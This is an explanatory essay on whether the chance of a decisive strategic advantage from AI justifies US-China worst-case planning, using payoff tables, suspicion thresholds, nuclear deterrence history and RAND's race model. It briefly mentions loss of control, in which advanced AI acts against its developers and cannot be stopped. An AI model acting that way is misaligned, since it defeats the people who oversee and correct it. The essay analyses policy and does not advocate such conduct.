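# Does the chance of a decisive advantage from AI make it rational to assume the worst about a rival?

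## What decisive advantage and worst-case planning mean

Governments competing to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge from incomplete evidence what their rivals are doing, which is an old problem in arms control. A mistake may be unusually dangerous with AI, because some strategists believe that the first state to build a powerful enough system could permanently dominate all others. Most of the debate concerns the United States and China.

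Suppose the United States and China have signed a restraint agreement, a deal to slow, cap or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Some months later, American analysts notice that a site in western China is drawing far more electricity than its declared purpose would explain. The site might house a secret training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, or it might be a commercial data center whose owner filed the wrong paperwork. The analysts put the chance of a secret project at one in ten, but they have little confidence in that estimate. If the project is real, China may be attempting a breakout, which means leaving or secretly breaking the agreement to reach a decisive lead before others can respond. If there is no secret project and Washington resumes full-speed development, it will have wrecked an agreement that was working. Should Washington assume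 that the project is real?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a similar case that could end more violently. One government mistakenly believes that its opponent is training the most advanced system yet in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has started to hide its work. The government considers firing missiles at the building. That would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

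### How large a lead is decisive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Definitions vary slightly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require this for most cognitive tasks, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require it for all of them. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. It might follow AGI quickly, since AI systems that can do AI research would help build better systems, which would then be even better at that research. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

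The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A country could have the best AI or the strongest army and still fall far short of this. The United States could stay ahead of China in AI for decades without gaining a decisive advantage, as long as China could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accordingly say that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

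In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants from any adversary, but it might still lose cities in the process. With an overwhelming advantage, its losses would also be negligible.

Delaney points out that supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, and that the United States would not automatically gain it by reaching some threshold a week before China. The word "race" is misleading because it suggests such a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the point with numbered levels of AI capability. A state with level-30 AI might well dominate a state with level-15 AI, but not necessarily one with level-29 AI. So a country that builds AGI a year before its rival may never hold a decisive advantage if its lead then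 shrinks, while a lead of only a month might be enough if an intelligence explosion turned it into a gap of many levels. The officials with the electricity report therefore need to know both whether a secret project exists and whether it could open a large gap before anyone responded.

### Capability, intentions and compliance

"Assume the worst about China" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which facts to assume. Officials might assume that China's capability is greater than it appears, with its laboratories further along than outsiders can see. They might assume that China's leaders intend to gain a decisive advantage and use it to subjugate other countries. Or they might make a narrower assumption about compliance, that the site in western China violates the agreement.

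A rival may be further ahead than it appears, may be cheating on an agreement, or may have hostile aims. Each can be true without the others, though people often confuse them. A state could keep every promise and still be further ahead than its rival thinks, because its researchers found a more efficient way to train models. A state with no wish to dominate anybody could cheat because it fears that the other side is cheating. And a state with hostile aims might comply for years because it expects inspectors to catch any violation.

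Different evidence also bears on each. Intelligence agencies and technical tests can assess capability, though this is difficult because AI is harder to count than missiles. Compliance is assessed through verification, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define as methods that provide information about whether an actor is meeting agreed obligations. If inspectors walked through the site and found only commercial servers, they would settle the question of compliance there, but they would learn almost nothing about what Beijing would do with a decisive advantage.

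Intentions are harder to establish. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers commitments about how a state would use powerful AI. A state could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification for a model's behavior, although existing training methods sometimes fail to make systems behave as intended. Delaney doubts such promises because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work on a state that had gained a decisive advantage.

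Bostrom distinguished having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* instead defines the advantage as requiring both the ability and the "plausible political will" to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology. In the essay's example, a terrorist group might find it acceptable to use a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humanity, but a democracy would not, so the same weapon might give a decisive advantage only to the terrorist group. This definition is reasonable for studying particular weapons, but Bostrom's distinction is more useful for judging a rival because it keeps a fear about what the rival could do from being mistaken for knowledge of what it would do.

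### Three ways to choose

Worst-case planning means choosing policy as if the most dangerous plausible account of the rival were true, whatever its probability. In expected-value planning, officials weigh each possible account by its probability and its consequences. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

To see how these can lead to different choices, suppose the United States can either keep the agreement or race. Racing means speeding up AI development to be first, but somewhat less safely. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the United States.

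| | China is complying | China is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 4 |

A worst-case planner looks only at the right-hand column and races, because 4 is better than 0. Someone using maximin compares the lowest number in each row and also races, because the lowest is 4 for racing and 0 for keeping the agreement. An expected-value planner needs a probability $p$ that China is cheating. Keeping the agreement is then worth $10(1-p)$ and racing is worth $6(1-p) + 4p$. At the analysts' estimate of one in ten, keeping the agreement is worth 9 and racing is worth 5.8, so the expected-value planner keeps the agreement.

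The answer changes if the evidence gets worse. The two options are equally good at $p = 0.5$, and above that the expected-value planner races too. This break-even point is the suspicion threshold: the highest probability that the rival is racing at which restraint is still the better choice. More generally, let $a$ be what a state loses by racing when its rival is honest, and $b$ what it loses by holding back when its rival cheats. If both are positive, the threshold is

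$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

In the table, $a$ and $b$ are both 4, so the threshold is one-half. If a successful breakout were much worse for the United States than it is in the table, $b$ would be larger and the threshold would be lower.

Worst-case planning and maximin lead to the same choice here, but they are different rules. A worst-case planner settles on a belief about the rival and then looks for the best reply to it. Maximin compares the worst outcome of each option, whatever its cause, and requires no belief about the rival. One such cause is loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can stop it. If racing could end that way, maximin might count against racing even where a planner convinced that the rival is cheating would still prefer it. Neither rule requires an estimate of $p$, which is much of their appeal to officials who distrust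 their estimate.

Expected-value planning can lead a country to race instead of trusting its rival or acting cautiously, as in an example from Katzke and Futerman. The United States is on the verge of building superintelligence, and its leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of it. If they wait, they see a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The example assumes that American leaders consider those two outcomes equally bad. Building then carries a 10% chance of disaster and waiting carries 20%, so they build. If the chance of losing control were 30%, they would wait by the same reasoning. A worst-case planner who treats the Chinese project as certain would build in both cases, because waiting would then seem certain to end in disaster. Maximin doesn't favor either choice, because the worst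 outcome is equally bad whether they build or wait.

### The security dilemma and two games

The discussion so far has treated China's conduct as fixed, but Washington and Beijing each have to guess what the other is doing, and each reacts to what it sees. This can create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. If the United States answered the electricity report by quietly building up computing power as insurance, Chinese analysts might see preparations for an American breakout. This could happen even if neither government had aggressive aims. Rendall and colleagues worry that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

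Two simple games model different versions of the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to represent the view of people who favor racing. State A's payoff comes first in each cell, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
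|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both restrained. A promise to restrain doesn't help by itself, because each side would gain by breaking it. An enforced penalty for breaking it might help by reducing the gain from racing.

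In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the AI case looks like this once one properly accounts for the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

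Mutual restraint is stable here, because a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 5 by doing the same and 3 by cheating. A mutual race is also stable, because a state that restrains alone gets 0. Two governments that both want restraint can end up racing merely because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. Delaney describes the resulting pressure on each side to defect first.

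The games differ in whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect greater danger, but that change alone would leave the first table a prisoner's dilemma. They get a trust dilemma by also lowering the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, on the grounds that a lead may not be decisive, and raising the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

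In a prisoner's dilemma, all the planning rules lead to racing, because a state does better by racing however much it trusts its rival. In a trust dilemma, worst-case planning and maximin still lead to racing (a payoff of 1 is better than 0), but an expected-value planner restrains if suspicion is low enough. So the dispute over what to assume about a rival has practical consequences mainly if the trust dilemma is the right model. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts instead from a prisoner's dilemma, but finds that adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

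Defenders of worst-case planning argue that a government should plan as if its rival were ahead or cheating, because if it wrongly trusted the rival, it might never get the chance to correct the error. They expect the first state to reach AGI to gain what Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, call an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage".

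Critics of worst-case planning reply that a government following it would treat every ambiguous report about its rival as a violation, and no restraint agreement could survive many such reports. Knowing that the other plans this way, each side would have reason to start racing first, which would lead to the race both feared.

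## The case for assuming the worst about a rival

Few advocates of worst-case planning set out their argument step by step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. The first state to build superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A state that lost to such a rival could never recover its position.
3. Warning of the rival's breakthrough may come too late for a response.
4. Preparing for the worst costs less than losing.
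5. So a government should plan as if the worst plausible account of its rival were true.

The argument needs only a real possibility of a decisive advantage, so someone who puts the chance well below one-half can still accept it. Irreversibility matters because governments usually correct their mistakes about rivals afterwards. A country that underestimates an enemy's tanks can build more tanks. Late warning matters because it rules out the obvious alternative of waiting for better evidence. If American analysts could reliably see a Chinese intelligence explosion coming a year ahead, Washington could keep a restraint agreement until then and race afterwards.

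The fourth premise leaves out the most, because it compares the loss with the burden of preparing without accounting for how likely the loss is. The conclusion follows only if the loss is fairly likely, or enormous compared with that burden. Defenders of the argument mostly rely on the size of the loss.

### The Gulf War as a model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the effect of a technological lead. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition at best roughly matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers to overcome an entrenched defender. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's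 figures, it had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. The example appeals to him largely because it shows that a state could crush a large, entrenched army without any miraculous invention.

The comparison between Iraq and superintelligence depends on how fast AI speeds up military progress. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of it into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq. A six-month lead would be worth only about five years of technology, which isn't obviously decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough, but that depends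 on a rapid intelligence explosion. In that case, a few months would separate roughly human-level systems from much more capable ones that could, for example, hack an opponent's military and shut it down.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors might locate the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage nuclear forces before anyone noticed, and robot factories might turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. These are forecasts about technology nobody has built, and the Gulf War comparison doesn't apply to a nuclear power unless they come true.

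Aschenbrenner thinks the loss would be permanent as much for political reasons as for military ones. A robotic army and police force that obeyed one leader would remove the risk of coups and popular revolts, and AI systems could use near-perfect lie detection to check every citizen for dissent. So a dictatorship that gained superintelligence might never fall. He admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and that it might leave other countries alone, but he is unwilling to rely on that given the party's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

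Aschenbrenner is similarly cautious about China's capability. When he wrote, he considered Chinese models at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, yet he urged Americans to "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He thinks a serious Chinese effort is likely as well as dangerous. China seemed able to manufacture adequate chips, it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the important algorithms. They might even steal a finished model that could do AI research, in which case China could start its own intelligence explosion without first catching up. Someone who thinks a serious Chinese effort is less likely would have to justify the same assumption by the size of the possible loss.

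### Why he expects breakout

Aschenbrenner considers an international safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see the advantage of getting it first. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and race ahead, and would know that its rival was tempted too, so he expects any agreement around the arrival of superintelligence to be extremely unstable.

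Aschenbrenner supports this with a comparison from nuclear arms control. The superpower agreements of the 1980s left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If two states keep 5,000 warheads each and one secretly builds another 500, the other can still destroy it. But if both have agreed to keep none, 50 secret warheads would make the cheater the only nuclear power of the two. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI agreement would resemble the second case, especially because the technology would be changing quickly. He mentions the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships after the First World War, as an example of arms control that such conditions made destabilizing.

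His alternative is for the United States to get ahead first and negotiate afterwards. Once it was clearly going to win, it would offer China a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on proliferation. A lead would also make the technology safer to develop, because American developers who were two years ahead could slow down for six months during an intelligence explosion, without falling behind, to check that they still controlled their systems.

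This is a good argument for the fourth premise, because it turns part of the drawback of preparing into a benefit. But it depends on the size of the lead. Aschenbrenner expects that if the United States were only two months ahead, it would race through its own intelligence explosion with no margin for safety, and he thinks even a narrow victory would probably be pyrrhic. His argument supports having a comfortable lead, but it gives much less support to racing if the country ends up neck and neck with its rival.

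### Trump and Sacks in September 2026

By September 2026, American officials were making a shorter version of the argument. On September 13, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", the Associated Press reported in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). At the White House on September 29, he described the race as having only a winner and a loser, and suggested there might be no second place, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство* (2026).

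Trump didn't say what the winner would gain. If he meant commercial leadership, a country that fell behind could catch up later, as companies often do, and the second premise would fail. His remark supports worst-case planning only if the winner would gain something like a decisive strategic advantage.

David Sacks, one of his main advisers on AI, gave more of an argument on Fox News. He said that China had already rejected a slowdown, and that the United States could not check whether Beijing was keeping any promise it made. He thought this made AI different from the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, adapting Ronald Reagan's maxim about arms control, "trust, but verify". The Associated Press quoted the remark in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

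Sacks's two claims support the argument to different degrees. A Chinese refusal to slow down is a current policy, which Beijing could change. An inability to verify compliance would be a more serious problem, because it would undermine even an agreement that Beijing had sincerely offered to sign. It would also directly support the third premise, since a government that can't detect cheating gets no warning of it. AI is harder to count than missiles, but that is far from showing that verification is impossible.

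In June, Sacks had estimated that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counted, as Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. This estimate is awkward for Aschenbrenner's case because, if it was right, the American lead was closer to the two months he fears than to the two years he hopes for.

The two men also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks during an intelligence explosion, and wants a lead partly to deal with them. Sacks told Fox Business that there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe. In September, in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of the fears, "I think this is becoming a panic". If Sacks is right, racing carries little risk, and the fourth premise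 is easy to accept. Aschenbrenner thinks racing is risky but losing would be worse.

Neither version rules out talking to China. Before Trump's May meeting with Xi Jinping, Sacks thought it was worth exploring common interests, including cybersecurity standards, according to the Fox Business article *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. In September, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, as ПРАЙМ also noted. A worst-case planner can accept such a channel because the United States loses little if China misuses it. A cap on training runs is harder to accept because the United States could lose its lead if China secretly cheated.

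### Why errors about missiles mattered less

American nuclear planners also assumed the worst. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* on September 18, 1967, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara argued that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. He meant the worst plausible case for both a potential attacker's capabilities and its intentions. His example was a surprise attack by the whole Soviet nuclear force on American weapons, command posts and cities. He said the United States had to be able to absorb such an attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. McNamara called this ability "assured destruction", and strategists also call it an assured second strike.

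He then said how much force was enough, which a planner worried about AI can't easily do. By his figures, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, with an average yield of over one megaton. He estimated that 400 of them, if they reached their targets, would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

That left a lot of room for error. Suppose American analysts had expected a surprise attack to destroy 40% of the alert weapons, when it would actually have destroyed 80%. Their estimate would have been wrong by a factor of two, but about 440 weapons would have survived. Malfunctions and Soviet defenses would have reduced the room for error, but it would still have been large. McNamara even said that whether Moscow was seeking the ability to disarm the United States was "in a sense" irrelevant, because Washington would keep enough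 weapons to retaliate whatever Moscow did.

Extra warheads added less and less because the first ones would already have destroyed the largest targets. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, published that office's estimates in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives these figures for an American retaliation:

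| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The second hundred warheads would have killed another 6% of the population and destroyed another 13% of industry, much less than the first hundred. Above 200 warheads, the damage would have kept rising, but the added damage per dollar would have fallen sharply.

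Washington could plan for the worst about Moscow and still limit how many missiles it bought. In the 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara opposed the military services' requests for larger forces, which would have cost almost $10 billion more over five years, because they would have destroyed few additional targets. Two years later, the *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, by budget director Kermit Gordon, described how McNamara had tested four possible forces under both "expected" and "pessimistic" assumptions about the balance with the Soviet Union. After absorbing an attack, the forces had to be able to destroy 150 cities, 30% of the population and half of industry. Even so, Gordon called the need for missiles beyond the 950 already in the budget "questionable".

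A mistake about whether Soviet forces could destroy American command posts might have been disastrous, even if a mistake about the number of Soviet missiles was not. In RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen warned that even large numbers of hardened missiles would not guarantee adequate retaliation, because the people who could order it also had to survive.

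In the 1970s some Americans feared that the Soviet Union could cripple their land-based missiles by firing 210 of its own 1,400. The other American forces could still have destroyed more than 70% of Soviet economic value, as Podvig describes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Critics of the SALT II arms treaty replied that the United States could not use those forces against Soviet cities, because the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to attack American cities in return. They doubted that the threat to retaliate was credible, and more warheads aimed at cities would have done little to resolve that doubt.

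Nobody has identified a level of AI capability comparable to McNamara's 400 delivered warheads, after which a rival's further progress would stop mattering. Defenders of worst-case planning argue that near an intelligence explosion, each additional month of lead might be worth more than the last, so underestimating China by six months could be fatal. They conclude that the United States has to stay ahead. Only one country can be ahead, whereas two can have an assured second strike, so their version of the rule is much more demanding than McNamara's.

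### Probability times loss

McNamara could set aside the question of what Moscow intended because he could afford to prepare for the worst anyway. Where preparing is more costly, a government has to compare the cost with what it stands to lose. Let $C$ be the cost of acting on a suspicion, $L$ the loss if the suspicion is true and the government does nothing, and $p$ the probability that it is true. Suppose for now that acting prevents the whole loss. The expected loss from doing nothing is $pL$, so acting is worthwhile when

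$$pL > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

This is the suspicion threshold from the earlier example in a slightly different form. The government loses $C$ by racing if its rival is honest and $L - C$ by holding back if its rival cheats, so $a/(a+b)$ becomes $C/L$. With a cost of 2, the confidence it needs falls quickly as the possible loss grows:

| Loss if the suspicion is true | Confidence needed to act |
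|---|---|
| 5 | 40% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

The American analysts put the chance of a secret project in western China at one in ten. Washington should keep the agreement if the loss would be 5 and act if it would be 100. At a loss of 100, it should act even if the analysts exaggerated and the true chance is only 3%.

If the loss is 1,000, the estimate of $p$ barely affects the choice. The government could ignore the suspicion only if it were at least 99.8% confident that the suspicion was false, and no analyst could honestly claim that much confidence from an electricity report. This is probably the best defense of worst-case planning, because here it leads to the same choice as expected-value planning. Officials don't need to estimate $p$, since any reasonable estimate would lead to that choice.

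Acting might not work. If racing prevented only half of the expected loss, the thresholds would double to 80%, 4% and 0.4%, so a slight suspicion would still justify acting when the possible loss is large. The harm from abandoning the agreement matters as much as the possible loss, because the threshold depends on the ratio between them. Someone who puts that harm at 20 instead of 2 needs 20% confidence to act on a possible loss of 100, and would keep the agreement despite the electricity report. People who consider racing dangerous in itself will put the harm higher still.

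The calculation also assumes that what China is doing at the site, and therefore $p$, stays the same whatever Washington does next. That is reasonable for a single building on a single day, but much less so for a policy that Beijing can observe over several years.

### Possibility and probability in international relations

Scholars of international relations debated this choice long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Great powers can always hurt one another to some degree, and none can be certain what the others intend, because outsiders can't see into leaders' minds and intentions can change when leaders do. He concludes that states that want to survive will fear each other and try to become as powerful as they can.

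A worst-case planner can be pessimistic about a rival without claiming that it is probably hostile. A Chinese government with no wish to dominate anyone in 2026 could have different leaders or ambitions by the time it had superintelligence. Good relations can't remove that risk, and a sincere promise made today would be of little help by then.

But a lack of certainty is compatible with almost any probability. An American official who is 99% sure that Beijing will keep an agreement is uncertain about its intentions, and so is one who is 40% sure. Stephen Brooks used the distinction between possibility and probability to separate two schools in his 1997 article "Dueling Realisms". Neorealists, in his account, assume that states respond to the mere possibility of conflict and therefore plan for the worst. Postclassical realists, as he called the other school, assume that states respond to its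 probability, which depends on factors such as geography, technology and economic pressures. Neorealism therefore predicts that a state will give up wealth for military readiness whenever the two conflict, while postclassical realism predicts that it will accept some military risk for a large economic gain if an attack is unlikely enough.

Brooks was comparing theories of how states behave, and common behavior can be unwise. So even if neorealists describe governments correctly, it doesn't follow that a government should plan by possibility. Weighing probability against loss gives a better reason to assume the worst, and it also shows when the distinction between possibility and probability stops mattering. With a cost of 2 and a loss of 1,000, a planner who weighs probabilities will race at a suspicion of 1%, just like one who asks only whether cheating is possible. With a loss of 5, they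 will disagree on how to respond to most of the evidence they see.

### Would any rumor be enough?

If larger losses justify action on weaker evidence, an unlimited loss would justify action on any evidence, because $C/L$ falls to zero as $L$ grows without limit. An anonymous post about a secret laboratory in Xinjiang would then be reason enough to abandon a treaty, if it had any chance of being true.

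An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the winner's monopoly as almost endless and fatal for the loser. It concludes with a warning that states that see the contest this way will race even if they know the technology is unsafe, because they consider certain defeat worse than a high probability of catastrophe.

Allowing unlimited losses also makes it impossible to choose between racing and restraint by comparing their expected losses. Someone could just as easily start a rumor that an American crash program would cause human extinction. If that loss is unlimited too, both options have an infinite expected loss. So a worst-case planner can't coherently treat only the loss from the Chinese threat as infinite.

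Defenders can reply that real losses are finite and that the feared case must be plausible. The first point is reasonable. Even a world under Chinese domination would contain people whose lives went better or worse, and Aschenbrenner allows that Beijing might behave responsibly. But a finite loss can still be large enough that a tiny chance of it justifies acting. If acting does 2 units of harm and the feared loss is one million units, a chance of one in 500,000 is enough. Ignoring suspicions below 1% is justified only if the loss is at most 100 times the harm of acting. There is no agreed scale for judging whether a country's permanent loss of independence is 100 or 10,000 times as bad as the collapse of a working agreement.

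Much therefore depends on the word "plausible". McNamara used it in his speech, and a U.S. Department of Defense paper, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, similarly describes measuring American forces against the worst conditions "that can be reasonably postulated". Engineers could to some extent judge which missile threats were plausible, because physics limits what a warhead of a given size can destroy. It is much less clear what would make a story about a secret AI breakthrough implausible.

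A government could set a minimum probability, say 1%, and ignore any suspicion below it. This would exclude the anonymous post, but it conflicts with the arithmetic, since at a loss of 1,000 a suspicion of 0.5% is well worth acting on. A defender could reasonably answer that estimates this small are mostly noise, and that for every unsupported story in which restraint leads to disaster there is another in which racing does. That seems right, but it requires the government to judge how probable the stories are. It would then no longer be planning for the worst "whatever its probability", at least for the small probabilities where the rule was supposed to be most useful.

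Another option is to require some physical evidence, such as unexplained electricity use or a large purchase of chips. This also excludes the anonymous post while allowing the report from western China. But a country of China's size will always have some sites that outsiders can't explain. Suppose there are fifty, each with a 1% chance of hiding a secret project. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one site hides a project is about 40%, which would justify action at any loss above 5. They probably aren't independent, because a government that is honest about one site is likely to be honest about the rest. In the extreme case, where either all fifty sites hide a project or none does, the combined probability is still only 1%, and a government facing a loss of 100 should keep the agreement.

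## The case that assuming the worst makes restraint impossible

Critics of worst-case planning think the chance that China is cheating depends partly on how Washington plans, whereas weighing a possible loss by its probability treats that chance as a fact about China alone. If American officials always act as if China were cheating, Chinese leaders gain little by complying. They also have reason to expect the United States to race, and will see American preparations that seem to confirm it. An agreement could then fail even though both governments had wanted it to work.

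### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose Washington thinks it is as likely as not that the site in western China hides a secret project, and Beijing lets inspectors in. The inspectors are imperfect and would find a real project only 60% of the time. A cheating China would therefore pass with probability 0.4, while an honest China would certainly pass. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability that the project exists falls to

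$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.29$$

A second clean inspection lowers it to 14% and a third to 6%. (This assumes that the inspections are independent, which is generous, since a disguise that fools one team may fool the next.)

A planner who is certain that China is cheating starts at 100%, and the same calculation still gives 100% after any number of clean inspections. The planner can only explain a clean result by concluding that China hid the project well. Few officials are that certain, but a worst-case planner might privately accept the figure of 6% and still make policy as if the project existed, because the worst-case rule ignores probability. Either way, Beijing has exposed its secrets to foreign inspectors, and Washington treats it exactly as it would have without the inspections.

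*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) gives a formal version of this problem for messages. Whenever two sides can exchange messages that don't directly affect their payoffs, one possible equilibrium is for both to ignore the messages. Inspections should be more credible than messages because they are harder to fake, but a planner who assumes the worst gives them no more weight.

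Defenders of the rule could reply that enough clean inspections would make a secret project implausible. But as with rumors of secret laboratories, this requires judging how probable the project is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. So the claim that no evidence can satisfy a worst-case planner applies to someone who follows the rule strictly, not to everyone who is very cautious about China.

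### Expecting to be suspected

Beijing can reason in the same way. Even if Chinese leaders are complying with the agreement and are confident that the United States has no aggressive aims, they have to consider what Washington believes about them. If they know that American officials assume China is cheating, they should expect the United States to race in self-defense, and may decide to race too. Baliga and Sjöström (2009) describe this worry in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, where a government with no hostile aims may be unable to rule out that its opponent considers it very hostile.

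An American promise not to seek dominance wouldn't help much, because Beijing's fear in this case is that Washington doesn't believe China. Chinese leaders would need evidence that Washington believed them, but a government that plans for the worst can't act on such a belief. The American attitude is also public, since Aschenbrenner published his advice to assume a full-throated Chinese effort and Sacks made his case on television.

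Preparing for the worst also sets off the security dilemma. Spare computing power, tighter secrecy and a plan for merging the leading laboratories look much the same to Beijing whether the United States wants them as insurance or to seek a decisive advantage itself. Baliga and Sjöström observe that there is little practical distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, even ordinary ones. If the preparations lead Beijing to race, American analysts may conclude that they were right to assume the worst.

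In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that such a program could start the race it was meant to respond to. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found that the commission had given no evidence for its claims that Beijing wanted AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Beijing may have such a plan anyway, but if it had none in 2024, the recommendation gave it a reason to consider one.

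### A model of the race

These arguments explain how suspicion could grow, but not how much of it an agreement could survive. A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American research organization RAND, helps answer the second question. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* describes two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives up some safety for speed.

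Exactly one country develops AGI first. It receives a payoff $A$, and the other receives $B$, which is still positive because a country can benefit from technology that it didn't invent. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability $x$, which is less than one-half. Whenever either country accelerates, both pay a cost $c$, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war between great powers. One country's expected payoffs are:

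| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | $0.5A + 0.5B$ | $xA + (1-x)B - c$ |
| Accelerate | $(1-x)A + xB - c$ | $0.5A + 0.5B - c$ |

Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first by $0.5 - x$, whatever the rival does. The value of that improvement is

$$g = (0.5 - x)(A - B)$$

If the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by $g$. The cost $c$ doesn't affect this comparison, because the rival has already imposed it on both countries. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating still gains $g$ but also incurs $c$, so the net gain is $g - c$.

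When $g$ is larger than $c$, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When $g$ is smaller than $c$, each country does best by matching the other. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the structure of a trust dilemma. For example, with $A = 120$, $B = 20$, $x = 0.2$ and $c = 40$, a country that stays at baseline gets 70 if its rival does the same and 0 if its rival accelerates. A country that accelerates gets 60 if its rival stays at baseline and 30 if its rival also accelerates.

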